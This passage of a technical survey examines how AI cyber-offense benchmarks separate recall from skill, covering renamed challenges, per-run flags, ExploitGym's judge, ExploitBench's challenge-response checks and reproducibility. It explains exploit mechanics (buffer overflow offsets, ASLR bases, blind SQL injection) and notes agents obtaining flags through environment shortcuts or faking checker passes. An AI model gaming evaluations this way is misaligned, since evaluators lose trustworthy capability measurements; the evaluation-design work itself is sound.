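To find out what models remember, rather than what they can read, researchers can remove the cues that might trigger a memory. *Reveree* did this by renaming challenges or rewording their descriptions by hand, without changing the programs. Three models then tried again at challenges they had solved in their original form. On picoCTF, no model's solve rate fell by more than 5 percentage points. The drops on NYU CTF Bench were larger:

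| Model | Drop after renaming | Drop after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.7 points | 7.7 points |
| Codex | 18.8 points | 12.5 points |
| GPT-5 | 30.0 points | 25.0 points |

Remembered methods might explain this pattern. A familiar name could lead a model to recall how somebody solved the challenge, and a new flag wouldn't prevent that. Remembered flags can't explain the pattern, because the models could recall some picoCTF flags but almost none from NYU CTF Bench.

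But the solve rates would probably have fallen even if the researchers had changed nothing, because they reran only challenges that a model had already solved. Some of those first solves were lucky. If a model solves challenge $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each attempt, its expected solve rate when it repeats the challenges it solved the first time is roughly

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i^2}{\sum_i p_i},$$

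which is below 100% unless every challenge it can solve at all is a certain solve. Take a model that always solves ten challenges and has an even chance on 20 others. It solves about 20 on the first attempt. When it repeats those 20, it solves the ten easy ones and about five of the others, so its solve rate falls from 100% to 75%. That is the same drop as GPT-5's on the reworded NYU challenges, with no change to any challenge.

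Repeated runs by Jang and colleagues show how large this effect can be. They ran Codex with GPT-5.4 five times on the same 25 Linux tasks, each time giving it the program that triggers the flaw. It solved between 8 and 13 tasks per run, for a total of 51 solves across 21 different tasks. No matter how those solves were distributed, a task solved in one run was solved in another at most 72% of the time on average. Rerunning only the solved tasks would therefore have lowered the solve rate by at least 28 percentage points on average.

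Kernel exploits are harder than most of *Reveree*'s challenges, so results on them probably vary more. *Reveree*'s comparison of four prompting strategies is a better guide to normal variation. Of the challenges that a model solved with at least one strategy, it solved 72% with all four and 10% with only one. From those figures, a model that switched strategies would fail about 8 to 10% of the challenges it had solved before, on average. Any real differences between the strategies would raise this estimate, while the easy picoCTF challenges, where results hardly varied, lower it.

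Opus 4.7's drop of 7.7 points is therefore unremarkable. GPT-5's drop of 30 points is harder to dismiss, although it represents only six lost solves out of 20. If normal variation made GPT-5 lose 10% of its solves on average, it would lose six or more about one time in 90. At 20%, which is possible on the harder benchmark, it would do so about one time in five. *Reveree* acknowledges that it made only one attempt per challenge. Repeating the unmodified challenges as well would have shown how much of each drop was due to renaming.

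Even a real drop after renaming could come from losing a useful hint rather than from memory. For example, players can tell what kind of cipher to expect from the names of picoCTF's Substitution and Repeated XOR. A model may also recognise a renamed challenge from the program itself, so a small drop doesn't rule memory out.

### Challenges with and without published solutions

If remembered solutions raise scores much, models should do better on challenges whose solutions are online. Wang and colleagues found the opposite. They gave 17 models three attempts at each of 150 cryptography challenges, 85 of which had official solutions online. Across all the models, the success rate was 27% on those 85 challenges and 42% on the other 65. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, solved 47% of the challenges with published solutions and 68% of those without. Every model showed a gap in this direction. (The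 results list DeepSeek-V3 at 10.59% on both groups, but it solved nine challenges in each, and nine out of 65 is 13.8%.)

Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination has not meaningfully inflated the scores. The result is evidence against a very large effect, but a published solution can't make a challenge harder, so the two groups must differ in some other way, most likely in difficulty. If the models would have solved only 17% of the 85 challenges without remembering any solutions, and memory added ten percentage points, the result would still be 27% against 42%.

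The researchers could have checked this by comparing human success rates in the two groups, since they had already collected competition results for 100 of the challenges to estimate how well human experts do. The groups also don't separate challenges a model could remember from those it couldn't. A challenge without an official solution may still have write-ups by players. And 102 of the 150 challenges date from 2024 or later, so some official solutions may have appeared too late for the models' training.

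*PentestEval* (2025) similarly compared publicly listed vulnerabilities disclosed before a model's training cutoff with newer and unlisted ones, and found that models did not consistently do better on the older group. But its tasks gave the models information about the vulnerabilities, so remembering the disclosures would have helped little.

Neither comparison contradicts the CTF-Dojo experiment, which measured how much a solution helps a model that can read it. It remains uncertain how often models can recall a solution without help.

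### Judging the attack as well as the flag

In May 2026, *ExploitGym* introduced a check on how the agent got the flag. For each task, the agent receives a program's source code, a description of a known flaw and an input that triggers it. The agent has to turn that input into an attack that runs its own code on the target. It can read the per-run flag only by gaining privileges it shouldn't have.

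*ExploitGym* calls capturing the flag "necessary but not sufficient". A second AI agent, the judge, reads the log and the exploit files. It rejects the solve if the agent used a different flaw or reproduced a known public exploit. The two-hour runs produced these results:

| Model | Flags captured | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 90 |
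| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Total | 575 | 369 | 206 |

The judges rejected 36% of the captured flags. *ExploitGym* attributes these rejections to agents using other flaws and doesn't report how many copied a public exploit, so the 36% doesn't measure recall. Usually, the agent had noticed a more useful flaw near the intended one. In rarer cases, it decided that the intended flaw was unusable and searched the program for another. *ExploitGym* regards finding other flaws as an important capability, but excludes these solves from its main score to compare agents on the same flaw. Some agents may also have remembered other flaws in old versions of the software, but the figures can't show this.

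The judges were accurate at recognising the intended flaw. Two researchers labelled a sample of logs by hand, 58 of which had clear answers. A judge running GPT-5.5 matched all 58 labels, and one running Claude Opus 4.6 matched 56. Claude wrongly accepted two of the 28 attacks on unrelated flaws. For most models, *ExploitGym* used both judges. They agreed on 294 of 313 captured flags, and people settled the other 19.

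However, the Claude judge was the only judge for the runs by Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. If it wrongly accepted 7% of attacks on unrelated flaws, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 accepted solves were false. The sample is small, so at 95% confidence the error rate could be as high as 24%, which would mean about 20 false solves but still leave Mythos Preview ahead of GPT-5.5.

The judges' error rate in detecting recall is unknown, because the researchers labelled only whether each attack used the intended flaw. An agent that remembered a public exploit for that flaw would pass this test. To reject the solve, the judge would have to recognise the exploit, and the log might not show where it came from. *ExploitGym* notes that complete solutions aren't widely available for its tasks, which reduces the risk. The exceptions include tasks from kernelCTF, Google's programme for Linux kernel exploits,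 whose entries come with working exploits and detailed write-ups.

It can also be unclear which flaw is intended. Most of *ExploitGym*'s tasks on ordinary programs come from CyberGym, a benchmark where agents must trigger known flaws. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, examined all 1,507 CyberGym tasks and labelled the materials of 338 (22.4%) inconsistent. In 110 tasks, the description and the software patch pointed to a different flaw from the one in the reference crash report. If *ExploitGym* inherited any of these tasks, its judge could reject an agent for following the description, or accept one that didn't.

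*ExploitBench* (2026), a rival benchmark, objects that an AI judge might score the same run differently if it judged it again. It uses fixed checks in code instead. These are repeatable, but a check that looks only at what an attack achieved can't show whether the agent remembered the attack.

People can read the logs instead if there aren't too many. In *CyberBinGym*, Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) also use a new flag for each task and audit the logs by hand. They reject flags that agents got from the test environment or through a command feature built into the target. This is manageable with 100 tasks and a best score of 20%. It would be harder for *ExploitGym*. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI has since reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 33.7% on it in longer runs, which is about 300 solves from one model.

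### Is remembering a method cheating?

Using a remembered method is part of ordinary expertise. Human security testers read write-ups to learn techniques, and nobody expects them to reinvent SQL injection for every website. The agent also has to make the method work on its particular target. *AgentXploit* argues that remembering a description of a publicly known vulnerability isn't enough, because its checker requires a successful attack on the running software. Wang and colleagues give an example from one challenge, where o4-mini-high tried a known attack without first checking whether the conditions that attack requires were met.

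When the aim is to assess risk, a remembered attack also matters, because it can still harm people who use the vulnerable software, even if the model learned it from a blog post. *MobileCybench* (2026), which tests agents on old versions of mobile apps, therefore treats a working exploit as evidence that the agent could attack that version of the app, but not that it discovered the flaw. In one case, the flaw had been public for more than two years before GPT-5.6 Sol's training cutoff. Agents may also have used information from the web, since they tried to fetch web pages in 28 of the 124 successful runs.

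The objection to counting recall is that most people use a benchmark score to predict what a model will do elsewhere. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) warns that write-ups in training data can make an agent look better at exploring, reasoning and discovering vulnerabilities than it is. A model that remembers that Parcel Desk keeps its secret in `notes` hasn't learned anything about other websites. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) suggests that knowing how CTF challenges are built could raise a model's score even on challenges it has never seen. The paper doesn't test this hypothesis, but it is plausible. For example, knowing that flags are often in `/flag.txt` helps a model in a test but not in an attack on a company that has no such file.

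Players in human competitions have long used programs that solve equations or search for inputs. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) argues that this was acceptable because the player still found the flaw, chose the tool and put the attack together. By that standard, an agent can fairly apply a known technique to a flaw it has recognised, but not replay the whole solution from memory.

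This seems the right distinction for a score meant to predict performance on new targets. General techniques should count because they carry over to other software, and the solution to a particular challenge should not. The strongest evidence that models can transfer techniques comes from previously unknown vulnerabilities, which Anthropic reports Mythos Preview found and exploited in every major operating system and web browser. The model couldn't have remembered solutions to those, although it presumably drew on techniques from older flaws, as a human expert would.

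Recall matters less when a score compares two agents built on the same model. *AgentXploit* points out that both agents have the same memories, though one may make better use of them.

Someone reading a log often can't tell which kind of knowledge an agent used. An agent that goes straight to Parcel Desk's tracking form may remember the challenge, or may just know that forms are a good place to start. If the harness renamed the `notes` table, an agent that understood SQL injection could list the tables and continue, but one that could only repeat the old request would get an error.

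## Randomizing paths, addresses and the check itself

Stored exploits depend on other details besides names like `notes`, and a harness can change those too without changing the vulnerability. In the table below, the heap is the part of memory where a program keeps data it creates as it runs.

| Detail | What a stored script does | What happens after a change | How an agent can find the new value |
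|---|---|---|---|
| Port | Connects to port 8080 | The connection fails | Read the instructions or scan for open ports |
| File path | Opens `/flag.txt` | The file isn't there | List folders or search for the file |
| Password | Logs in with the password from a write-up | The target refuses the login | Repeat the step that revealed the old password |
| Buffer size | Sends a fixed amount of filler | The bytes after the filler land in the wrong place | Measure the distance |
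| Memory address | Reads from or jumps to a fixed address | The program crashes or returns unrelated data | Make the program disclose a current address |
| Heap layout | Assumes that two objects are neighbours | The script overwrites something else | Rearrange the objects and check the result |

A new port offers little protection, because the harness normally gives the agent the target's location. A new file path can make a challenge impossible. If the intended flaw lets an agent read any file by name but not list folders, the agent has no legitimate way to find a flag moved to a random path unless something else in the target reveals that path. A new password has to replace the old one everywhere, including in the clue that leads the agent to it.

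Programs ask the Linux kernel for services, such as opening a file, by number, and exploit writers usually take these numbers for granted. Red Balloon Security's *Hacking Randomized Linux Kernel Images* describes a challenge at the DEF CON convention in 2025 that shuffled these numbers, so an exploit using the usual ones would request the wrong service. The organisers also had to patch every program on the system that used the old numbers.

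### A buffer whose length changes

Suppose Parcel Desk also has a program that prints address labels. It copies the customer's name into a 64-byte buffer without checking the name's length. The return address, which tells the program where to continue when the current function ends, is stored 72 bytes after the start of the buffer. An unused function in the program prints the staff note.

A write-up's script sends 72 bytes of filler followed by the eight-byte address of the unused function. The program jumps to that function and prints the note. If the harness rebuilds the program with a 96-byte buffer, the return address moves to byte 104. The script's 80 bytes then fit inside the buffer, so the program prints a strange label and keeps running.

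An agent that understands the attack can measure the distance. It sends a long text in which no short sequence occurs twice, and the program crashes when it tries to continue at an address made of eight characters from that text. Those characters start at position 104, so the agent knows how much filler to send. It still has to look up the unused function's address in the rebuilt program, in case that has moved too.

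The protection is weak if only a few lengths are possible. ForAllSecure gives the example of ten instances of a buffer overflow challenge generated from one template. With ten equally likely lengths, an old script would work one time in ten, and a script that tried all ten would always work if the target restarted after each crash. A model can also edit a script it remembers. Changing the length therefore tests whether the model can adapt a known attack, but not whether it could have found the attack by itself.

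### Moving addresses and rebuilding programs

Operating systems already randomize memory addresses to make attacks harder. Address space layout randomization (ASLR) loads a program's libraries, and often the program itself, at a different place each time it starts. Each of these moves as a block, so the address of anything inside it is

$$\text{address} = \text{base} + \text{offset}.$$

ASLR changes a block's base address on each start, so a remembered address will almost certainly be wrong. Offsets from the base stay the same until somebody rebuilds the software, so an agent that remembers them needs to learn only one current address in the block. It can subtract that item's offset to get the base and then calculate every other address.

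To invalidate remembered offsets, the harness has to rebuild the program so that its contents move. Wijayadi and colleagues did this for CyberBinGym, which gives agents a vulnerable and a patched version of each of 100 real programs, without source code. They recompiled both versions and removed function and variable names, partly to reduce contamination. They saw no apparent memorization of specific vulnerabilities in the logs they inspected. Recompiling once protects against exploits published for earlier builds, but each program's offsets then stay fixed, so a model could learn them from published logs.

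CyberBinGym also randomizes the path of a small helper program that gives access to the flag. The flag is a random secret in `/flag.txt`, which only the administrator account can read, while the vulnerable program runs under an ordinary account. The helper has administrator rights, and the harness puts it at a random path inside `/opt/cybingym`. An attack that can only read files as the ordinary user fails, and so does a stored command with an old helper path. An agent that can run commands can list the folder and find the helper, so the random path adds little difficulty, but it makes the flag better evidence that the agent could run commands.

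Wijayadi and colleagues then tested whether standard protections would stop the strongest agent, Codex running GPT-5.6. They took the 20 programs it had exploited and rebuilt them with several defences, including one that lets ASLR move the main program as well as its libraries. Codex exploited only two of the 20. In one, it worked out the memory layout from addresses in the program's diagnostic messages. In the other, it couldn't fully determine an address, so it connected repeatedly until an attempt succeeded.

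In another program, a stack canary stopped Codex. This is a random value in front of the return address, which the program checks before returning. The canary changed with every connection, so Codex couldn't work it out one byte at a time.

Like the drops in *Reveree*, the fall from 20 exploits to two overstates the effect of the defences because the researchers reran only tasks that the agent had already solved. In a separate test, Codex attempted 20 tasks three times each. The reported success rates correspond to seven exploits on five tasks, with two tasks exploited twice and three only once. When one run produced an exploit, another run of the same task therefore did so only 29% of the time. At that rate, rerunning the 20 exploited programs without any changes would have produced about six exploits. This estimate is based on only seven exploits, but it suggests that much of the drop was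 ordinary variation. Wijayadi and colleagues also say that differences in the agent's search and failures in delivering attacks to the target contributed to the result.

### Asking for a value that didn't exist a moment ago

A flag normally stays the same throughout a run, and the agent only has to retrieve it once. A challenge-response check instead creates a random value when the agent claims to have an ability, and the agent must then use that ability on the value.

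DARPA, the US military's research agency, used such checks in the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between automatic hacking systems that ended in 2016. The contest's *Understanding Proofs of Vulnerability in CFE* describes two kinds of proof. An exploit could show that it controlled the target by setting certain processor registers, including the one that holds the address of the next instruction, to values agreed at the start of the attempt. Or it could show that it had read the target's memory by returning random data that the contest's system had placed there.

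According to Cyber Grand Challenge's *Submitting a Challenge Binary*, this data filled a memory page at a known, fixed address, and any four consecutive bytes from the page counted as a correct answer. An exploit could therefore hardcode the address but not the answer. Accepting any four consecutive bytes also made guessing easier. A page of the usual 4,096 bytes has 4,093 places where four bytes can start, so a random guess would be right about once in a million attempts instead of once in 4.3 billion.

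*ExploitBench*, from May 2026, randomizes both the value and its location. Its targets are 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. V8 keeps JavaScript's data in a sandbox, a restricted region of memory, so an attacker usually has to gain control inside the sandbox before breaking out. An agent that claims it can read memory inside the sandbox goes through this check:

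1. The agent submits a JavaScript file containing a function that takes a memory location and is supposed to return the number stored there.
2. The harness runs the file in a copy of V8 with extra checking functions, and the file passes the agent's function to one of them.
3. The checker writes a random 32-bit number at a location in the sandbox and calls the agent's function with that location.
4. The agent passes the round if its function returns the number.
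5. The harness repeats the test twice with new random values and different heap noise, which means that other objects in memory are arranged differently.
6. The agent gets credit only if it passes all three rounds.

Each new submission gets new random values too, so earlier wrong answers don't help. The chance of guessing all three numbers is

$$\left(2^{-32}\right)^3 = 2^{-96}.$$

The agent can call each checking function only once per round, so it can't try a list of answers. The checker reports results through a separate channel, because an agent could otherwise fake a pass by printing the expected message. The harness also disables V8's functions for reading files, because they might expose the random values.

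Other abilities have similar checks. To test writing, the checker looks for the expected value at the expected location. To test reading outside the sandbox, it puts a 64-bit secret there for the exploit to read. To test whether an exploit controls what V8 executes next, the checker reserves a page at a random address and makes it inaccessible. The exploit has to make the processor jump there, and the checker confirms that the resulting fault occurred at that address.

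The highest level requires running the attacker's own machine code. The checker generates a name containing 64 random bits, and the exploit must give that name to V8's main thread, the part of the engine that runs the JavaScript. JavaScript has no command for this, so the exploit has to ask the operating system directly. (A later passage in the paper describes code that prints a supplied name instead, which would be much weaker evidence.)

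### What the repeated rounds catch

A hardcoded address can be right in one round but will usually be wrong in the next. ExploitBench's audit of 615 runs found 429 submissions with hardcoded addresses, and none earned credit for the address. The paper describes these addresses as leaked or guessed, and its main example, `0x12345678`, looks like a placeholder, so the count is not a measure of how often models remembered an address.

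The three-round rule is also meant to exclude unreliable exploits. If an exploit works in each round with probability $p$, it passes all three with probability $p^3$, so one that works half the time passes only 12.5% of the time. But agents can submit as often as their limit of 300 turns allows, and they keep credit for any ability they have demonstrated once. After $g$ submissions, the chance of at least one pass is

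$$1-(1-p^3)^g,$$

which is 74% for the same exploit after ten submissions. The rule defeats fixed addresses much more effectively than it measures reliability.

The 41 flaws are public and write-ups exist, so an agent could remember a complete exploit. A good published exploit finds the addresses it needs while it runs, so new heap noise wouldn't stop it. The agent would have to adapt the exploit to ExploitBench's checking functions, but that is much easier than inventing the attack. *ExploitBench* reports that the agents seemed to draw on general techniques rather than copy whole exploits, but it doesn't claim to have ruled out memorization. The benchmark's instructions told models that they had no prior knowledge of any vulnerability and should ignore anything they thought they knew, which may have made them less likely to mention what they remembered.

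### One flag or sixteen checks

A flag shows that the agent reached a secret, whatever route it took, while challenge-response checks show which abilities it had along the way. ExploitBench tests 16 of these abilities, from reaching the faulty code to running machine code.

The extra detail is useful when a task is too hard for most models. In ExploitBench's main test, only Anthropic's Mythos Preview reached the highest level, on 18 of the 41 flaws. If the only test had been a flag that required running machine code, the other eight models would have scored zero. With the separate checks, Gemini 3.1 Pro demonstrated at least one ability inside the sandbox on 16 flaws, Claude Opus 4.7 on 12, and Claude Haiku 4.5 on none.

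This detail takes far more work to build:

| | Retrieving a per-run flag | ExploitBench's checks |
|---|---|---|
| What a pass proves | The agent obtained this run's secret | The exploit had a particular ability in three different memory layouts |
| What it leaves open | How the agent got the secret | Whether the agent remembered the method |
| What somebody has to build | A secret file and, in CyberBinGym, a small helper program | About 1,000 lines of code inside V8 and a 2,600-line server |
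| Use on other software | Usually needs only a new hiding place | Needs new checks designed for that software |
| Work after the run | A person or an AI judge may have to examine the route | Automatic scoring, with an audit for attempts to cheat |

The checks can also reject real attacks. Exploits that run their code on one of V8's helper threads or launch an existing program get no credit at the highest level. *ExploitBench* acknowledges that a helper program that prints a per-run flag, as in ExploitGym, is better for counting the flaws that allow any kind of code execution. Many web challenges would gain little from a more elaborate check, because the attack consists entirely of reading the secret.

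### When randomizing a target raises the score

In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, scores rose when details of the challenge environments were randomized. They should have fallen if the models relied on remembered details. Two models attempted CTF-Dojo's challenges up to four times each. In one condition, the environment was the same every time. In the other, each attempt had different ports, file paths, timestamps and installed packages, as well as added code that did nothing. Challenges that generated their own flags also got new ones.

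After four attempts, Qwen3-Coder had solved 169 challenges at least once in the fixed environments and 211 in the randomized ones. DeepSeek-V3 had solved 156 and 217, respectively.

New flags can't explain these gains. Changing a flag removes any solves that depend on recalling the old one, so that change alone should lower the score or leave it the same. The many challenges with stored hashes also kept their original flags. The experiment changed everything else at the same time, so it can't isolate the effect of the new flags.

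Repairs probably account for part of the increase, because a new configuration could work where an earlier one had been broken, as the researchers note. A fault in a fixed environment spoils all four attempts, while a randomized environment gets four chances to work. If a fraction $b$ of set-ups is broken at random, and a model solves a challenge whenever the set-up works, randomizing multiplies the number of solves by

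$$\frac{1-b^4}{1-b}.$$

With $b = 0.2$, that is an increase of 25%, the same as Qwen3-Coder's. DeepSeek-V3's increase of 39% would need about 29% of set-ups to be broken. Models don't solve every working challenge, so the real fractions would have to be higher. That seems like a lot, since 98% of the challenges passed tests of whether they started and responded. Those tests could miss an unreachable flag, but probably not in a fifth of all challenges.

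Models also did better in the randomized environments after a single attempt, when there was no earlier fault to repair. The researchers think that variety prevented "brittle overfitting to environment artifacts", but the models weren't trained between attempts, so they couldn't overfit to the fixed environments. Variety may have led them to try different approaches, which would increase the number of challenges solved at least once in four attempts. To measure the effect of new flags, the researchers would need to check that every set-up works, then change only the flag.

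### Twenty-four versions of one program

*Capture the Flags*, from February 2026, presents Evolve-CTF, a tool that changes the text of a program but not its behaviour. It turns a challenge written in Python into 24 versions, including the original. The tool can insert loops that never run, conditions that have no effect, unused functions, misleading comments, all four together, or nothing. It can also rename everything in the original code and run the result through an obfuscator, a program that makes code hard to read. With six choices of insertion and the option to use or skip each of the other two changes, there are $6 \times 2 \times 2 = 24$ versions. The tool runs a known solution on each one to confirm that it still works.

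The researchers made families from 14 InterCode-CTF challenges and two from Cybench. They tested nine models, some with more than one reasoning setting, for a total of 13 configurations. Each configuration attempted every version five times, so each kind of change had 1,040 attempts:

| Change to the program | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 98.0% |
| New names | 97.3% |
| Misleading comments | 97.0% |
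| Added loops | 88.5% |
| All four kinds of insertion | 64.0% |
| All four, plus new names | 55.7% |
| Obfuscator, alone or with other changes | 22.9–28.8% |

The scores for obfuscated programs overstate the models' ability. In three of the 16 families, the agent only has to run the program to get the flag, and models solved nearly all of these programs however unreadable the code was. If they solved every program in those three families, their success rate on the other 13 was only about 5 to 12%.

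Adding code makes a program longer and harder to understand, even for someone who has never seen it, so the lower scores don't show that the models had been relying on memory. Agents used nearly twice as many commands on programs with all four kinds of insertion as on the originals, mostly to search for the relevant lines. Across the experiment, 97.9% of failures came from reaching the limit of 200,000 tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In one obfuscated challenge, an agent recognised that the code was compressed but made a mistake unpacking it. It eventually wrote a correct script, then ran out of tokens.

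The high scores after renaming don't rule out memory either. Evolve-CTF doesn't change the challenge's description or flag, so a model could still recognise the challenge or submit the flag from memory. *Reveree* did the reverse with its renamed and reworded challenges. Combining both methods with a per-run flag would remove more of the cues and make the old flag useless.

Rewriting the program this way would not change the idea behind the attack. All 24 versions of Dynastic, the Cybench cipher described earlier, shift each letter according to its position in the message. The added loops and strange names may hide the line that does this, but a model that remembers the solution knows what to look for and how to reverse it. Removing that advantage would require giving the program a different flaw, which would make it a new challenge.

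## Repeating a run whose answer has changed

Suppose one laboratory tests an agent on Parcel Desk in March and another repeats the test in June. With per-run flags, the two agents look for different strings. How much this matters depends on what the second laboratory wants to do:

- **Replay one run.** It sends the commands from the March transcript to an identical target and checks whether the responses match.
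- **Repeat the experiment.** It runs the agent again and checks whether the score is similar.
- **Rescore an old transcript.** It applies a checker to the March log without starting a target or a model.

Each of these needs different records:

| Record | Replay one run | Repeat the experiment | Rescore a transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Its value, or the seed or key identifier that reproduces it | Only its format | Its value or hash |
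| Target | Image digest | Source version, repairs and dependencies | Not needed |
| Harness | Version | Version, limits and network settings | Checker version, to reproduce the old score |
| Model | Not needed | Exact name, settings and date | Not needed |
| Transcript | Every command and response | Not needed | Tool outputs and submissions |

An image digest is a hash of a Docker image's contents. It is a better record than the image's name, because the name can later point to different contents. XBEN-099, for example, uses a database image called `mongo:latest`. By the time pwnkit's developers investigated the challenge, that name pointed to version 8, which could not run on their Apple computer's emulated processor.

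If the harness puts the flag in the image at build time, the image's digest changes with every run. The digest still identifies the image for a replay, but laboratories that want to compare their targets need the source version and the digest of the base image.

### Running the agent again

An exact replay has to use recorded commands, because a model rarely makes the same choices twice. Keeping the old flag matters most when the commands depend on it. For example, an agent that reads a secret one character at a time may choose each request based on the last answer, so its requests fit only the original flag. When the commands don't depend on the flag, replaying them against a new one is more informative, because retrieving it shows that the attack works. However, the replay may fail only because the commands contain an expired login cookie or an old memory address.

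Repeating an experiment doesn't require the old flag, and results vary for reasons other than the flag change. *Baselines Before Architecture* ran OpenAI's coding agent Codex with GPT-5 twice on the 104 XBOW challenges, with new flags each time. Codex solved 70 challenges in each pass. It solved 59 challenges in both passes and another 22 in only one.

Fixed flags wouldn't have prevented this. The pwnkit build file gives each challenge the same flag every time, yet the agent's results still change. According to 0sec's *the XBOW benchmark methodology and verification*, pwnkit solved XBEN-061 in eight turns, then failed it with the same model and settings. 0sec had taken the first result as a sign that the settings were better. It now wants ten runs per challenge before adopting new settings as the default. It estimates that the agent succeeds in 20 to 40% of attempts on most hard challenges.

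The harness can also change between experiments. The Inspect Evals version of Zhang and colleagues' benchmark dropped the MOTP task in March 2026, so an agent that solves 20 tasks now scores 51.3% instead of 50%. In June, the developers changed how users configure the sandbox. The documentation names Kubernetes as the default sandbox in one place and Docker in another. The Docker version has unrestricted network access, while the Kubernetes version can block chosen websites. If a report doesn't name the sandbox and its network settings, readers can't tell whether the agent could look up write-ups.

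### Rescoring a saved log

Inspect can separate scoring from running. According to the AI Security Institute's *Scoring Workflow*, the command `inspect score` applies a checker to a saved log and by default keeps the old scores next to the new ones. A researcher who finds that a checker was too lenient can therefore correct the results without repeating the runs. The AI Security Institute's *Log Files* adds that Inspect keeps a history of manual corrections, which can include who made each one and why.

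This works with per-run flags only if the log contains the correct flag for every attempt. A checker that reads the flag from the target can't do so after the harness deletes the container, so it should copy the flag into the log when it first scores the run.

When resuming an interrupted evaluation, Inspect reuses finished attempts if it can match their identifiers. If those identifiers included the flag, a new set of flags would prevent any match, and the harness would repeat the finished attempts. Making each identifier from the challenge's name and the attempt number avoids this.

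*Baselines Before Architecture* scores a run by searching the transcript for a string whose hash matches the planted flag's. A hash is enough for rescoring if the flag has a known format, because the checker can hash everything that looks like `FLAG{...}`, but not if the flag appears in pieces or in an encoding that nobody anticipated. The flag is no longer valid after the run, so a harness may as well store the flag itself.

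An expired flag is also safe to publish, though the method that found it may not be. *Baselines Before Architecture* covers 1,456 attempts, but its public files include only two sample transcripts, with the flags removed. The researchers withheld the full logs to avoid distributing a collection of exploits. Removing the flags protected nothing and prevents readers from rescoring even those two runs. *Mako* prints an expired flag and withholds the exploit. This is safer, but the printed flag proves little because the team that reports finding it also planted it.

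*ExploitBench* instead publishes all transcripts from publicly available models. Readers can check its results, but future models can learn from the exploits. The CTF-Dojo experiment showed how useful a solution can be even with its flag removed. A laboratory that wants to keep using its challenges could give reviewers the complete logs and publish only the scores.

An evaluator has to keep its logs, whatever it publishes. 0sec reported that pwnkit solved 91 of the 104 XBOW challenges without access to their source code. When it recounted from stored result files, it found only 22, because its program ignored files from any batch that ended with an error. Including them raised the count to 74. Some of the older files had expired, so 0sec could no longer fully reconstruct the original figure.

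### Seeds and shared instances

To replay a run, a harness can use the stored flag. If it computes flags from a secret key or a private seed, the key's identifier and the run id are enough. Publishing the seed afterwards is harmless if nobody uses it again. But if every laboratory keeps a benchmark's default seed, they all get the same flags, and a model can learn them like any other static flag.

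A small fixed set of instances has the same weakness. Even if the harness chooses one of 100 instances at random, other details may show the model which one it has. If only one instance uses a 96-byte buffer, a model that has seen the published set can recognise that instance and recall its flag.

*VAST* (Wan, 2026) describes a system that generates web challenges and gives them new surface identifiers at each reset. Wan presents this as a way to reduce the reuse of published answers, not as proof that models haven't memorized the tasks.

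A seed fixes the values that the harness chooses, but it can't control the exact timing of programs running at the same time. Wan acknowledges that attacks that depend on this timing can have different outcomes from one run to the next. *ExploitBench* states that its result depends only on the submission and the seed, which seems too strong for unreliable exploits.

Seeds are still useful for comparing models fairly. Suppose two models know the same exploit script, which works on half of a challenge's instances. If each model gets its own random instance, their results differ half the time, although they are equally capable. Using the same seed gives both models the same instance, so their results always match.

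If the two runs shared everything, they would also share the flag, which might reach the second model through saved notes or a published log. The harness can avoid this by generating details such as buffer lengths from a shared private seed and giving each run its own random flag.

### How the flag's format changes the attack

Suppose Parcel Desk's tracking page no longer prints database results and only answers "found" or "not found". An agent can still use SQL injection to ask yes-or-no questions about the staff note, a technique called blind SQL injection. Each answer reveals at most one bit. A flag of $L$ random characters from an alphabet of $a$ equally likely characters therefore takes about

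$$L \log_2 a$$

requests. For 32 hexadecimal characters, that is $32 \times 4 = 128$. For eight, it is only 32.

These figures assume that the agent knows which characters the flag can contain. If it allows for every ordinary keyboard character, it needs seven requests per character, or 224 for the longer flag. If it tries the 16 hexadecimal digits one by one, it needs an average of about 8.5 requests per digit, or 272 in total.

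A script can send all these requests in a single turn, but some agents send them one at a time. With Mako's default limit of 100 turns, such an agent could extract eight digits but not 32. Length matters even more when the answers are unreliable, as they can be if the agent has to infer each bit from how long the page takes to load. If it misreads 1% of the bits and never checks them, it gets the whole flag right with probability

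$$0.99^{32} \approx 72\% \quad \text{or} \quad 0.99^{128} \approx 28\%.$$

Flag length could affect real comparisons, because the XBOW benchmark includes three blind SQL injection challenges and harnesses use flags of different lengths. Mako's flag has 32 hexadecimal digits, which take 128 yes-or-no requests to extract, while pwnkit's has 64, which take 256.

Some characters in a flag can also cause problems. A quotation mark can break the database command that plants the flag. A web page may display `<` correctly but encode it as `&lt;` in its HTML, so a scan for the original flag would miss it. Some databases ignore case when they compare text, so an agent using blind injection may recover the right letters in the wrong case.

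A flag's prefix and format also give the agent information. XBEN-079 contains a decoy, `FLAG{I'm_a_Script_Kiddie}`, that a simple attack reaches first. 0sec reports that pwnkit found the decoy and stopped looking. The real flag had 24 hexadecimal digits after the same prefix, and the harness rejected the decoy because its format was wrong. An agent that knew the format in advance could also have rejected the decoy and kept looking.

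A challenge should therefore keep its flag's length, alphabet and prefix fixed and change only the random value. The format can differ between challenges, since some, like Dynastic, need letters. Researchers comparing static and per-run flags should also give both the same format. If they replaced a short phrase with 32 random digits, a blind attack would take longer, and they might mistake the resulting drop in score for the effect of removing recall.

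### When an old target no longer builds

Each new flag for an XBOW challenge requires rebuilding the challenge. The build downloads software from the internet, and that software may have moved or changed since someone wrote the build instructions.

On 7 April 2026, 0sec, which develops pwnkit, tried the original XBOW benchmark on a clean machine and reported that 39 of the 104 challenges no longer built. Of these, 36 failed because they used Debian Buster, an old version of Linux whose packages had moved to an archive. Another failed because it needed a package with known security flaws, which a newer installer refused to install. 0sec described the last two as failing when they started, so only 37 failed to build.

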